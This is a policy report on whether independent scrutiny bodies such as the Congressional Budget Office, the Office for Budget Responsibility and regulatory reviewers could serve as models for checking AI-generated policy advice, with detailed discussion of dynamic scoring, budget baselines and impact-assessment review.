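# Independent scoring bodies as models for verifying AI policy advice

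## What scoring bodies do, and the argument for copying them

Independent scoring bodies are public offices that check a government's figures for people who cannot check them themselves. The two best known are the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created in 1974, and the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which dates from 2010. They are examples of scrutiny bodies, which are public institutions, separate from the government of the day, that check its analysis or conduct. Public auditors and the offices that review draft regulations are also scrutiny bodies. AI systems now write some of the analysis that ministers and legislators use, which raises the question of whether similar bodies could check that too. Most of the evidence on this question comes from budgets and regulations, not from AI.

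### A number the legislator cannot check

A legislator might have to vote on a change to farm subsidies using a ten-year cost estimate from a finance ministry that wants the bill to pass. She cannot reproduce the estimate because, unlike the ministry, she has neither the underlying payment records nor a staff of economists. She can only trust the number or distrust it on principle, and neither is a good basis for a vote.

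The US Congress was in roughly this position until the mid-1970s. A 1921 law had made the president responsible for proposing an annual budget and given him a bureau, now the Office of Management and Budget, to prepare it. Congress had nothing comparable, according to CBO's own history. Alice Rivlin, CBO's founding director, recalled in a speech that appears as Brookings' *40th Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office* that members relied on the executive's estimates and were often suspicious of them. The conflict peaked when President Nixon impounded funds, refusing to spend money Congress had appropriated. Congress responded in July 1974 with a budget act that created a budget committee in each chamber and CBO to supply them with figures. CBO opened in February 1975.

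CBO's main product is the score, an official estimate of what a proposal would do to the budget, measured against a baseline over a fixed number of years. The baseline is CBO's ten-year projection of what happens if current law stays as it is. It gives proposals a common point of comparison and is not meant as a prediction, since Congress will certainly change the law. Analysts take a bill exactly as written, estimate how people would respond (for example, farmers might plant different crops under a new farm policy), and publish the difference from the baseline. By convention, they usually leave out effects on the size of the whole economy. Estimates that include those effects, called dynamic estimates, have long been disputed. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, a staff of about 270 produces 600 to 800 estimates a year, plus around 400 quicker ones for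 bills on the House's fast track.

CBO works for Congress. The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director, Congress sets its priorities, and committee staff can get confidential preliminary estimates of half-finished ideas. CBO calls its estimates "only advisory", since the budget committees enforce the budget rules and are free to use other numbers. CBO also doesn't recommend policies, because it holds that such choices involve value judgments it shouldn't make. Rivlin settled on that rule early and credits it with helping the office survive.

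The British complaint was different: since 1997 the government had been measuring itself against fiscal rules using forecasts in which the chancellor made the key judgments, as the 2010 announcement in MPA's *Chancellor creates Independent Office for Budget Responsibility* explains. In his lecture *The Office for Budget Responsibility*, Chote (2011), the OBR's first permanent chairman, says that several outside bodies warned between 2002 and the 2005 election that the official borrowing forecasts were too optimistic. The government dismissed the warnings until after the election, then raised its deficit forecasts and announced tax rises and spending cuts. It could always answer critics by pointing out, correctly, that it had data they lacked.

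Chote takes his diagnosis from the economists Lars Calmfors and Simon Wren-Lewis, who listed six reasons why democratic governments borrow too much. Most are about incentives: elections come soon, interest groups lobby for their own benefit, and future taxpayers have no vote. The reason that shaped the OBR is unequal access to information. The OBR therefore took over the official forecast, with a right to draw on the data and expertise of the tax authority and the spending departments. It uses the forecast to judge whether the government has a better than even chance of meeting its own fiscal targets, and it projects the public finances 40 to 50 years out. It also examines the costings of each budget measure, which the Treasury still produces. The OBR can agree, disagree, or say that it had too little time or information to judge. In the spring 2011 budget, when it had 15 staff, it accepted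 every costing except one, which arrived late and concerned a poorly understood tax base.

It is less clear whom the OBR serves than whom CBO serves. Parliament wrote the OBR's duty into law, the Treasury sponsors it, and the chancellor normally builds the budget on its forecast. In a later review, HM Treasury described the OBR's purpose as building credibility and trust, which suggests that its real client is anyone who has to believe the forecast, such as an MP, a voter or a buyer of government bonds. As the Institute for Government's *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)* explains, the chancellor can still reject the forecast and plan on other assumptions. Parliament also gave the OBR a much narrower remit than CBO's by confining it to the current government's existing policies, so an opposition MP could not ask it to cost her party's alternative.

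In 2011 Chote said that every existing independent fiscal watchdog was advisory. He thought no country had handed fiscal decisions to experts because people agree far less about the goals of fiscal policy than about keeping inflation low. This matters for AI because the goals of policy in general are at least as contested as those of budgets.

### Four kinds of checking

"Checking" covers several different jobs, and an argument from one of them does not automatically carry to the others.

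- In scoring, the checker produces the official estimate of a proposal's effect on the budget, using its own baseline and methods.
- In reviewing, the checker reads an analysis that the government has written and judges whether it is good enough.
- In auditing, the checker goes into a programme or a system, usually once it is running, and examines the records to see how it works and whether it follows the rules.
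- In rival estimating, another body publishes its own figure for the same thing, and readers can compare the two.

Real institutions mix these roles. CBO scores bills, but it acts as a rival estimator when it re-estimates the president's budget using its own economic forecast. The OBR reviews Treasury costings. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research institute that Chote ran before the OBR, has no official standing but has offered independent estimates for years. Chote concedes that a watchdog doesn't strictly need official status if it needs only public information. It does need that status when it has to see information the government would otherwise keep private.

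### AI already in the work

In this report, AI policy advice means a recommendation, forecast or analysis that an AI system has wholly or largely produced and that someone uses to make public policy. The term covers the reasoning behind a rule when a department has AI write it, but not the use of AI to translate documents or sort public comments.

The US Department of Transportation appears to be heading for the second. ProPublica reported in January 2026, from department records and interviews with six staff members, that the department planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule could go from idea to White House regulatory review in 30 days. According to the meeting notes, he wanted "good enough" rules. At a demonstration the month before, the presenter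 said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing, though one attendee noticed that the sample rule seemed to lack regulatory text. Some of this may be salesmanship, and two technology officials in the administration suspected that the department was exaggerating when it claimed to be leading a federal effort. Still, a staff member briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time.

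The best-known case in Congress is the "Byrd Bot", an AI tool that the Republican Study Committee, a conservative House caucus, used to prepare a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, released in January 2026. The Senate can pass certain budget bills by simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but the Byrd Rule requires every provision in them to have a budgetary effect. The Senate parliamentarian, an unelected official, advises on which provisions qualify, and in 2025 she ruled against several that Republicans wanted in their tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) quotes the caucus's stated aim of writing compliant text and heading off Democratic challenges. The developers trained the tool on thousands of Byrd Rule documents, and Jodey Arrington, who chairs the House Budget Committee, told Deseret News (2026)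 that it would help his side anticipate the parliamentarian's objections or "litigate it" with her.

Using AI to study a scoring body is no more improper than lawyers studying judges, but it raises a difficulty for any checker that explains its methods. CBO publishes its methods and some of its computer code so that outsiders can test its work. The same material would help a government's AI system produce proposals that score well under CBO's conventions, regardless of their effects in practice.

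The supporting agencies also want such tools. In March 2026 the Library of Congress asked for an extra $5.4 million for an AI platform, partly to analyse legislative data for the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members. The acting librarian warned that both the library and Congress would fall behind without one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

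Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay part of its A$440,000 fee (about US$290,000) for a government report that cited nonexistent papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025). Deloitte admitted using generative AI, and Willison (2025) quotes the note in the corrected version, which replaced the July 2025 original that September. South Africa withdrew an entire draft national AI policy, which its Cabinet had approved for public comment in the spring of 2026. The communications minister pulled it by the end of April because at least six of its 67 references were fabricated, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. The draft would have set up several new AI watchdogs, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026).

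A US court case had greater consequences, but AI's involvement is less certain. In August 2026 a federal judge's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) blocked a new health department policy on teen pregnancy prevention grants while the lawsuit continues. Officials had supported the policy with studies that appear not to exist, which the judge called a hallmark of AI (HealthDay, 2026). That inference rests on the type of error and does not establish that anyone used AI. The same caution applies to the White House's "Make America Healthy Again" report of May 2025. *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025) records that officials replaced seven fabricated citations and that the press secretary would not say whether AI had played a part.

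Journalists, academics and litigants exposed these errors, and the published accounts do not credit a standing scrutiny body with catching any of them. I'm inclined to think this neither makes a case for building such a body nor shows that outsiders already do the job, because the errors were so easy to find. Anyone with a library catalogue can discover that a paper does not exist, but no such simple check will reveal a badly chosen assumption about how many people will claim a benefit, which is the kind of thing budget offices routinely argue about.

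*The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) makes the wider point that governments built their review systems on the assumption that people produce the analysis. It cites a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o made up about one in five of its citations, and did so more often on obscure topics. GPT-4o is an old model, so the overall rate is weak evidence about current ones. The tendency to make up more citations on obscure topics is more worrying than the overall rate, since a reader is also least likely to notice them there.

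### The argument for copying them

Supporters of an AI counterpart to CBO or the OBR need something like the following argument.

1. Independent checks change what governments do.
2. Checkers can stay independent.
3. They can recruit and keep competent staff.
4. They can check advice from systems more capable than their own tools.
5. AI recommendations can be checked apart from the values they carry.

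Therefore, comparable bodies could verify AI policy advice.

"Verify" here can mean either certify or contest. Certifying means declaring publicly that a recommendation or a system meets a stated standard. Contesting means publishing specific objections or a rival estimate without ruling on the whole. Certifying needs all five premises to hold in a strong form, while contesting needs less, because a checker who finds one serious mistake is useful even if she misses three others. Proposals for new bodies differ a good deal in which of the two they call for.

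Fiscal experience bears directly on the first three premises but does not settle them. Rivlin and Ed Balls differed on whether checks change anything. Rivlin said in Roll Call's *The Budget Act Comes of Age* (2014) that scoring had made both branches much more conscious of what new laws cost. She founded the office, so she is hardly neutral, and a government can be conscious of a cost and incur it anyway. Balls, as the Labour government's chief economic adviser, doubted in 2004 that independent experts would have made any practical difference. Chote quotes him and treats his doubt as fair.

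Independent scoring bodies can lose their funding or be closed. Chote warned that some governments had created watchdogs with great fanfare and then cut their budgets when they spoke out, and the OBR has since had troubles of its own. The closest precedent for an AI body may be the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress set up in 1972 to advise it on science and technology and closed in the 1990s after some 750 reports, even though it had able staff and bipartisan support. Rivlin's explanation, in her Brookings speech, is that Congress cannot do without budget estimates, because the power of the purse is central to its constitutional role, whereas science policy is not. If she is right, a body that checked AI advice on budgets would be less likely to be closed than one that checked AI advice on everything.

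A body that checks AI policy advice could copy CBO's staffing only in part. CBO shows that a legislature can keep a few hundred economists and policy analysts, but most people who understand advanced AI systems work for the companies that build them, on pay that Congress cannot match, as Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes. Congress's audit office has nonetheless expanded its science and technology team from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019.

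The premise about more capable systems is new. The OBR had only 15 people to check the work of the Treasury and the tax authority, and it lacked data and staff, but its forecasters could follow a costing from start to finish if they had the spreadsheet and enough time. If an AI system reasons better than the checker and her tools, she might have every document and still miss the mistake. Rights of access, which mattered most in the British reform, would then be necessary but not sufficient. Speed makes this worse. The OBR could decline to endorse a costing that came too late, but a department that drafts a rule in 20 minutes can send its reviewers a great many late submissions.

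Fiscal bodies mostly avoid value judgments. CBO estimates what a bill would cost and leaves Congress to decide whether the result is worth the money. The Dutch planning bureau comes closer to political choices. Chote reports that it assessed the economic and fiscal consequences of nine parties' manifestos before an election, but not which party deserved to win. Both offices start from a proposal that somebody else has chosen. An AI system asked how to spend a grant budget may choose an option and estimate its effects in the same answer, with an unstated judgment about whose interests count for more built into its ranking. A checker could confirm every figure in that answer and still have no view on whether to follow it.

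## Scoring a policy: the dispute over dynamic estimates

A budget score is harder to check than its dollar figure suggests, because the figure depends on choices that somebody makes before calculating it. The same law can therefore have two very different scores without either being a mistake. In July 2025, CBO estimated that one law would cost $3.4 trillion over ten years under one baseline and save $366 billion under another, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025).

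The law was the 2025 reconciliation act, which its supporters call the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget bills by simple majority. The act made the expiring 2017 tax cuts permanent, increased spending on defence and immigration enforcement, and cut food stamps and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

### How a score is made

A score starts from the current-law baseline. CBO has little freedom in drawing it up because a 1985 deficit-control law prescribes the assumptions. It also doesn't try to predict court rulings, or changes in administrative policy that the government hasn't officially announced. For the 2025 act, CBO used the baseline in *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2025), published that January, so it measured a law signed in July against an economic forecast from the previous December.

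CBO then estimates the effect of each spending provision, and the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), a separate office of Congress, estimate the effect of each tax provision. The 1974 budget act, as amended, makes JCT's revenue estimates the official ones, and CBO copies them into its own table. JCT produced most of what newspapers called the CBO score of the enacted law. CBO (2025) shows the law reducing revenue by about $4.5 trillion and spending by $1.1 trillion over ten years, which adds $3.4 trillion to deficits.

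Both offices allow for changes in behaviour. People bring income forward or push it back when tax rates change, and some drop out of a programme when its rules tighten. CBO's estimate that the act would leave 10 million more people without health insurance in 2034 depends on such judgments. A conventional estimate includes these changes but assumes that the policy doesn't raise the country's total income.

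The choice of ten-year window has a large effect on the total. CBO counted the act's effects from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2034, although fiscal 2025 had less than three months left when the president signed the act and most of the provisions had yet to start. Moving the window forward a year raises the conventional cost with interest from $4.1 trillion to $4.5 trillion, according to *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for smaller deficits.

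Expiry dates, by contrast, let drafters lower a bill's score by ending provisions earlier. The act's new tax breaks for tips and overtime pay end after 2028, so the score includes only a few years of them. CBO estimated that making ten of the temporary provisions permanent would add $858 billion, which would bring the total with interest to about $5 trillion, according to *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*, a summary by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum.

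Official scores also leave out interest on any debt the bill adds, so $3.4 trillion (without interest) and $4.1 trillion (with interest) are both correct conventional estimates for the enacted law.

### What a dynamic estimate adds

For a dynamic estimate, analysts also work out how a bill would affect hours worked, investment, productivity, inflation and interest rates, and what those changes would do to the budget. CBO (2026) explained how it did this for the 2025 act in a February working paper.

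CBO combines two models. For 2025 and 2026 it relies on a model of demand, in which output rises because people and governments spend more. It lowers that model's weight to 75 percent in 2027, 50 percent in 2028 and 25 percent in 2029, and gives the remaining weight to a model of the economy's capacity to produce. From 2030 it uses only the capacity model.

In CBO's demand model, a policy's effect depends partly on who gets the money. CBO assumes that some households can't borrow or save, so they spend all their extra income within the year. The rest spread a windfall over their lifetimes and spend two cents of each extra dollar. CBO estimates that 95 percent of households in the poorest tenth can't borrow or save, against 8 percent in the richest tenth, so a benefit for poor households raises demand far more than a tax cut of the same size for rich ones. CBO then applies a multiplier to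 the added demand. In its central estimate, each extra dollar of demand raises output by a total of $1.15 over the first year, with a range of $0.38 to $1.90. Over two years the central estimate is only $0.50, partly because the Federal Reserve tends to raise interest rates when demand pushes up prices.

The capacity model is a standard formula:

Y = A × K^0.4 × H^0.6

Y is the most the economy can sustainably produce, K is the services of its capital (buildings, equipment, software), H is hours worked, and A is productivity. Output growth is roughly productivity growth plus 0.4 times capital growth plus 0.6 times growth in hours. CRFB reports that CBO expects the act to raise the labour supply by an average of 0.4 percent, which by this formula would add about 0.24 percent to output.

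Most of the extra work comes from lower tax rates on additional earnings. Some comes from people who lose Medicaid or food stamps, or who must now work to keep them, and some from students who skip college because loans have become less generous. Immigration enforcement reduces the amount of work by shrinking the labour force. The largest incentive to invest is a rule that lets firms deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately.

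Government borrowing offsets part of the gain in investment. When the Treasury borrows more, it takes savings that would otherwise have financed private projects, and interest rates rise. Economists call this crowding out. CBO assumes that each percentage point added to the ratio of debt to gross domestic product (GDP) eventually raises the ten-year interest rate by almost 0.02 percentage points, and that a one-point rise in that rate cuts private investment by 4.6 percent a year. Together, these assumptions imply that adding one point to the debt ratio reduces private investment by a little under 0.1 percent a year.

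Analysts have to choose each of these numbers, and their choices change. CBO now assumes that households spend less of a temporary windfall than it did when it analysed the 2017 tax cuts, because newer research suggests they do. It considers its estimates for the 2025 act particularly uncertain in three areas: work requirements, auctions of radio spectrum, and how state governments would adjust their own budgets. An equally honest team could read the same research and choose different values.

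### The House bill in numbers

The House passed its version of the bill on May 22, 2025. The conventional estimate showed revenue falling by $3.7 trillion and non-interest spending falling by $1.3 trillion, which added $2.4 trillion to primary deficits (those that exclude interest). CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO* gives the components of the later dynamic estimate, and the table below adds them up one at a time.

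| House-passed bill, 2025–2034 | Change ($ billion) | Running total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional estimate, without interest | | 2,416 |
| Interest on the bill's own borrowing | +551 | 2,967 |
| Growth: $124 billion more revenue, $39 billion more spending | −85 | 2,882 |
| Higher interest rates on debt the government would owe anyway | +441 | 3,323 |
| Further interest on the bill's own borrowing | +76 | 3,399 |

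Growth improved the budget by $85 billion, but higher interest rates cost $441 billion plus $76 billion. The net effect was to add $432 billion to deficits, raising the estimated cost of the bill from $3.0 trillion to $3.4 trillion.

A bill can enlarge the economy and still cost more once its economic effects are counted, because it can also raise the interest rate on federal debt. CBO expected output to be 0.5 percent higher on average. Federal revenue is about 17.5 percent of GDP, according to CBO's February budget outlook (CBO 2026), so the extra output would bring in about 0.09 percent of GDP a year. CBO also expected the ten-year interest rate to be 0.14 percentage points higher. The federal debt is about as large as GDP, so once the government had refinanced all of it, the extra interest would come to about 0.14 percent of GDP a year. If the debt had been half as large, the extra revenue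 might have exceeded the extra interest.

The official dynamic figure was $2.8 trillion, as CBO told the House, rather than $3.0 trillion or $3.4 trillion, because the scoring conventions count higher interest rates on the baseline debt but not interest on the bill's own borrowing. Budget professionals also made mistakes with these distinctions. The rows in American Action Forum's *CBO's Dynamic Score of the OBBBA* (2025) add up to about $3.3 trillion, not the stated $3.4 trillion, because they omit the $76 billion. One total in CRFB's table omits the $39 billion. Any reader can find these errors by adding up the figures, but a badly chosen multiplier would be much harder to spot.

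The final law differed from the House bill, and so did its dynamic estimate. According to CRFB's account of CBO's February 2026 figures, growth reduces primary deficits by $280 billion through 2034, but higher interest rates add $405 billion in costs. The net cost of $125 billion raises the total from $4.1 trillion to $4.2 trillion. CBO expects the law to raise output by an average of 0.7 percent. It expects private investment to be 2.3 percent higher in 2027, but only 0.6 percent higher by the end of the decade as borrowing crowds it out. CBO estimates that the law will add a total of $4.7 trillion to deficits from 2026 to 2035.

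### Should Congress ask for them?

The House has changed its rules on dynamic estimates several times. In 2003 it began to require a separate economic analysis of major tax bills, for information only. In 2015 a Republican House told CBO and JCT to include macroeconomic effects in the official estimate. Democrats dropped the requirement when they took control in 2019, and Republicans restored it in 2023. House Rule XIII(8) now applies it to major legislation "to the extent practicable". Brady's *CBO Reforms Would Increase Effectiveness, Aid Lawmakers* explains that the usual threshold is a budgetary effect of 0.25 percent of GDP.

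Brady, who works for the research arm of the National Taxpayers Union, wants dynamic scoring used more widely. He points out that Republicans like it for tax cuts and Democrats for spending. Philip Swagel, CBO's director, told the House Budget Committee in 2024 that using dynamic scoring more was among his top priorities.

The best argument for dynamic estimates is that a conventional score also makes an economic assumption, which is that the policy won't change the size of the economy. For a multi-trillion-dollar tax law, that is almost certainly wrong. Suppose that two bills would each add a trillion dollars to the debt before counting economic effects. One cuts tax rates on extra earnings, and the other pays for more government purchases that don't add to the country's capital. CBO's methods paper explains that the tax cut would tend to raise the ratio of debt to GDP less, because it gives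 people a reason to work and invest, which increases GDP. A legislator choosing between the bills would want to know about this difference, but a conventional score would show them as equal.

Sceptics can accept all of this and still object to making the dynamic figure official, because it is uncertain and can arrive too late to inform a vote. The top of CBO's range for the first-year multiplier is five times the bottom, and outside groups that modelled the House bill disagreed about whether it would leave the economy larger or smaller in 2034. The House voted on May 22, but CBO and JCT didn't finish the dynamic estimate until June. CBO published its dynamic estimate of the final law seven months after the president signed it.

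Some Republicans had expected growth to pay for the bill, and the budget resolution behind it assumed it would. CRFB found no credible estimate that supported this. The dynamic score made the bill look worse, which is some evidence that the method doesn't automatically favour tax cuts. Congress should probably get both figures, with a published range around the dynamic one. Brady similarly asks for confidence intervals on cost estimates generally.

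### How accurate is CBO?

Critics of CBO often cite its forecasting record. RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) calls its forecasts "almost always wrong" and notes that it underestimated corporate tax receipts by 25 percent in fiscal 2022, 10 percent in 2024 and 9 percent in 2025. Three misses in the same direction deserve attention, especially since the White House argues that the economy will do better than CBO expects.

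CBO publishes an evaluation of its projections each year. For fiscal 2025, CBO (2026) compared the outcome with its projection from June 2024, adjusted for laws that Congress had passed since. The projection was 6 percent too low for revenue and 2 percent too low for spending. The deficit was smaller than projected by 0.7 percent of GDP. Since the 1980s the average error, ignoring direction, has been about 6 percent for revenue, 3 percent for spending and 1.1 percent of GDP for the deficit, so the 2025 errors for spending and the deficit were smaller than usual. Corporate taxes are less than a tenth of federal revenue but are much harder to predict, with an average error of 18 percent.

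The errors are far larger in some years. CBO's projection for 2023 understated the deficit by 3.9 percent of GDP. CBO (2024) called this error unusually large and named actions the administration took after the projection as the largest factors in that year's errors. The 2024 deficit was also larger than projected, by 1.1 percent of GDP (CBO 2025). From 1985 to 2022, however, CBO overestimated the deficit about two-thirds of the time, so it has not habitually made the budget outlook seem better than it was.

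Many of the misses come from the rule that policy stays fixed. In January 2025 CBO projected $76 billion in customs duties for the year, because it had to assume that the tariffs then in force would continue. The new administration raised them, and the government collected $195 billion. Without customs duties, the error in the June 2024 deficit projection shrinks from 0.7 to 0.3 percent of GDP. The reverse happened in 2026. In February CBO counted higher tariffs as reducing deficits by $3.0 trillion over ten years, but by the summer it reported in its *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy* that further changes in trade policy would add $0.9 trillion to its projected deficits for 2027 to 2036. Because the revision came from a change in policy, it would be unfair to call it a failure of economic modelling.

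This record covers baselines one or two years ahead, though, and people mostly argue about the scores of particular bills. CBO adds the estimated cost of new laws to its projections before comparing them with what happened, so the comparison doesn't separate out mistakes in a bill's score. *Scoring the Score Keepers*, by OpenTheBooks, an advocacy group critical of CBO, accepts that the routine forecasts have been generally reliable but says CBO missed badly on the 2010 health law, the 2009 stimulus and the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act. Brady supports a bill that would require CBO to compare its scores of major laws with the results.

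Such reviews would help most with narrow provisions, where the government can count the claims and payments, and much less with dynamic estimates. A score is the difference between two futures, one with the law and one without it, and only one of them happens. If output in 2030 is higher than CBO expected, the act may have worked better than the model predicted, or something unrelated may have raised output. Policy advice from an AI system will often have the same problem. A good record of forecasting unemployment or tax receipts would be some reason to trust the system, but it would not show that the system can correctly estimate a policy's effects.

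### One law, two baselines

The dynamic effects of the enacted law came to $125 billion. Changing the baseline moved the score by almost $3.8 trillion, about 30 times as much.

CBO usually measures bills against a current-law baseline, under which the 2017 tax cuts end on schedule and extending them costs money. Extending them costs nothing on a current-policy baseline, which assumes they continue. The budget resolution for the 2025 act let Lindsey Graham, the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, switch to the current-policy baseline. JCT estimated the effect of extending 26 provisions of the 2017 law, and CBO then measured the Senate's bill against a baseline that already included those extensions. The bill would save $508 billion on that baseline. Dillard (2025) reported in *Senate tax bill would add $3.3 trillion to U.S. deficits, CBO says* that it would add nearly $3.3 trillion to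 deficits on the current-law baseline.

The choice of baseline also had legal consequences, because the Byrd Rule bars a reconciliation bill from increasing deficits in the years after its budget window. CBO found that the Senate version would not increase those deficits when measured against Graham's baseline. The enacted law would increase them when measured against CBO's own baseline.

The White House has a serious argument for using current policy as the baseline. A family whose tax rate is the same in 2026 as in 2025 has not received a tax cut in any ordinary sense, and a baseline in which its taxes jump describes a future that few politicians wanted. The Council of Economic Advisers' *One Big Beautiful Chart Book* (2025) calls that baseline the "current law tax hike baseline". CBO's baseline also departs from the law as written in some respects. Brady notes that it treats one-off emergency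 spending as recurring every year and assumes Social Security and Medicare will pay full benefits even after their trust funds run out. Supporters of the current policy baseline can reasonably ask why CBO should extend spending past its legal limits but not tax cuts.

In notes to its tally under the pay-as-you-go budget law, the White House (2026) puts the act's true effect at a saving of $1.4 trillion, about $1 trillion more than CBO found on its own current-policy baseline. The council's economists also expect far more growth than CBO does. CRFB considers their estimate far outside the mainstream and says that growth would offset a little over half of their conventional figure for the law's cost. Even with that much growth, the law would add to deficits on the current-law baseline. The council's charts of falling deficits also include tariffs, deregulation and other spending cuts, so they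 may fairly describe the president's whole programme, but they are not a score of this law.

The main reply is that Congress chose the expiry dates itself. When it passed the tax cuts in 2017, the score included their cost only up to the date they would end. If a later Congress can treat their extension as free, nobody ever counts the cost of the later years. Any party could use the same method to pass a new benefit for two years and then make it permanent at no apparent cost. House Budget Committee Democrats' *CBO Confirms the Republicans’ Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit* (2025) also calls the alternative estimate internally inconsistent about expiring policies. The criticism has merit, because the estimate treated the 2017 tax cuts as permanent but let the new breaks for tips and overtime expire on schedule.

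The critics have the stronger argument, at least on how much the government will have to borrow, because the Treasury will borrow the same amount whichever baseline the Senate uses. A current-policy baseline works well for showing a family how its tax bill will change, but it gives Congress a poor picture of what it has committed to pay for.

CBO could not settle the matter because the 1985 law required one baseline and the Senate's budget resolution required another, so it produced both estimates and labelled them. It has more control over its models, but the House decides whether to ask for dynamic estimates, and the scoring conventions determine which interest costs count. Even when an honest scorer does every calculation correctly, the sign of its estimate can therefore depend on someone else's instructions.

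AI policy advice is open to the same problem, perhaps more so. If a department's AI system reports that a plan will save money, a checker could confirm every step of the calculation and still not notice that someone in the department chose the baseline. She would need to see the system's instructions as well as its answer, and to rerun the analysis on the obvious alternative baseline. An AI system might make that easy enough to do for every bill, and might deliver dynamic estimates before the vote. The Senate would still have to decide which baseline to use. In 2025 legislators got an estimate on the second baseline because Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee, asked for it, and CBO sent him a letter with both estimates.

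## Reviewing an impact assessment: OIRA and the EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board

CBO could give Merkley a second number because it has its own models. Most offices that check regulations only review an impact assessment, the government's own written analysis of a rule or law's expected costs and benefits, and send it back if it isn't good enough. Reviewing takes much less work than scoring, so a small office can cover everything from telecoms to farm policy. But the reviewer relies on the department's information and has no estimate of its own to compare with a bad but well-written one.

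The two leading examples are the US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) and the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board. They are scrutiny bodies only in a loose sense, because each belongs to the executive whose work it checks, even though it is separate from the department that wrote the analysis.

### OIRA

OIRA is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the Executive Office of the President. Its main authority is Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. An agency must send OIRA every "significant" rule before publishing it, once as a proposal and again in final form. A rule is significant if it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or if it raises new legal or policy issues. The second criterion gives OIRA some discretion over which rules it reviews.

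The order gives OIRA 90 days to review a rule, according to Regulation Writers. OIRA considers, among other things, how well the agency has quantified the benefits. Other agencies and White House offices comment on the rule's policy, legal merits and fit with the president's agenda, former OIRA officials explained in Communications Daily's *Path for FCC in the OIRA Review Process Seems Unclear and Cumbersome* (2025). OIRA can then clear the rule, often after the agency has changed it, or return it with a letter explaining what is wrong. The agency can't make substantive changes after clearance. OIRA completed 450 reviews in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*.

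Agencies that Congress designed to be independent of the president, such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), were mostly exempt from OIRA review until 2025. That February, President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which requires "so-called independent agencies" to submit their significant rules to OIRA (Federal Register, 2025). The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks (Reg Report, *Trump, in executive order, asserts control over all agencies*, 2025). In May 2025 OIRA completed its first review of an FCC rule since 1982. OIRA review is hard to combine with the FCC's own procedure, because FCC commissioners vote on their rules and sometimes edit them just before adoption.

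OIRA's standards for cost-benefit analysis also changed. They are set out in Circular A-4, and a 2023 edition began to apply to final rules on January 1, 2025, according to the Biden White House's *Regulatory Matters* page. At the end of that month, Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to reinstate the 2003 edition, which gives less weight to benefits far in the future. The order also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) keeps the older requirement that agencies issue a rule only if its benefits justify its costs.

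Some rules fit this kind of analysis badly, whichever edition applies. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) excerpts an article by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who want OIRA to exempt rules on taxes and benefits. A benefit payment costs the taxpayer roughly what the recipient gains, so adding up costs and benefits leaves out the main question of who should have the money.

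### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The European Commission has an almost exclusive right to propose EU laws, and its departments write the impact assessments. The Board, which dates from 2015, reviews the drafts before the Commission adopts a proposal. It now has a chair, four Commission officials, and four outside experts on fixed terms. Its opinion on a draft can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative. A department that gets a negative opinion must revise and resubmit its assessment. If the second opinion is also negative, the commissioners can still go ahead with the proposal.

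The department submitted its assessment of the Industrial Accelerator Act, a proposal to help heavy industry cut its emissions, in August 2025, and the Board rejected it. According to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment accompanying the proposal for an Industrial Accelerator Act* (2026), the draft didn't explain how the problem would develop without a new law, although the EU already puts a price on industrial emissions. The draft also didn't analyze total costs or how far firms would pass them on to customers.

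The department resubmitted on October 30 with a new table of costs and benefits for 2030, which showed a negative net benefit for its preferred option and a positive one for another. The Board asked the department to justify choosing the less efficient option. It also told the department to reconcile business cost figures that differed between parts of the document, and to be more open about the limits of its modelling. Then it gave a positive opinion with reservations and allowed the initiative to proceed.

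The review made the analysis more transparent, since anyone reading the file can now see that the preferred option did worse on the Commission's own figures. The Board could not make the department choose the other option, and it should not have that power, because a government may have good reasons to accept a net cost. But the Board approved the assessment before it had seen the justification for the department's choice.

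### Does review improve the analysis?

*Continuity, Change, and Priorities* (Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall, 2013) examines the quality of the analyses behind major rules that US agencies proposed between 2008 and 2010. Evaluators scored each analysis against a fixed list of criteria. Quality varied widely but was generally low, even though OIRA had reviewed the rules. Conservative-leaning agencies tended to produce better analysis under President Obama, and liberal-leaning agencies under President Bush. This is probably because an agency close to the president's priorities can get a rule through with weaker analysis.

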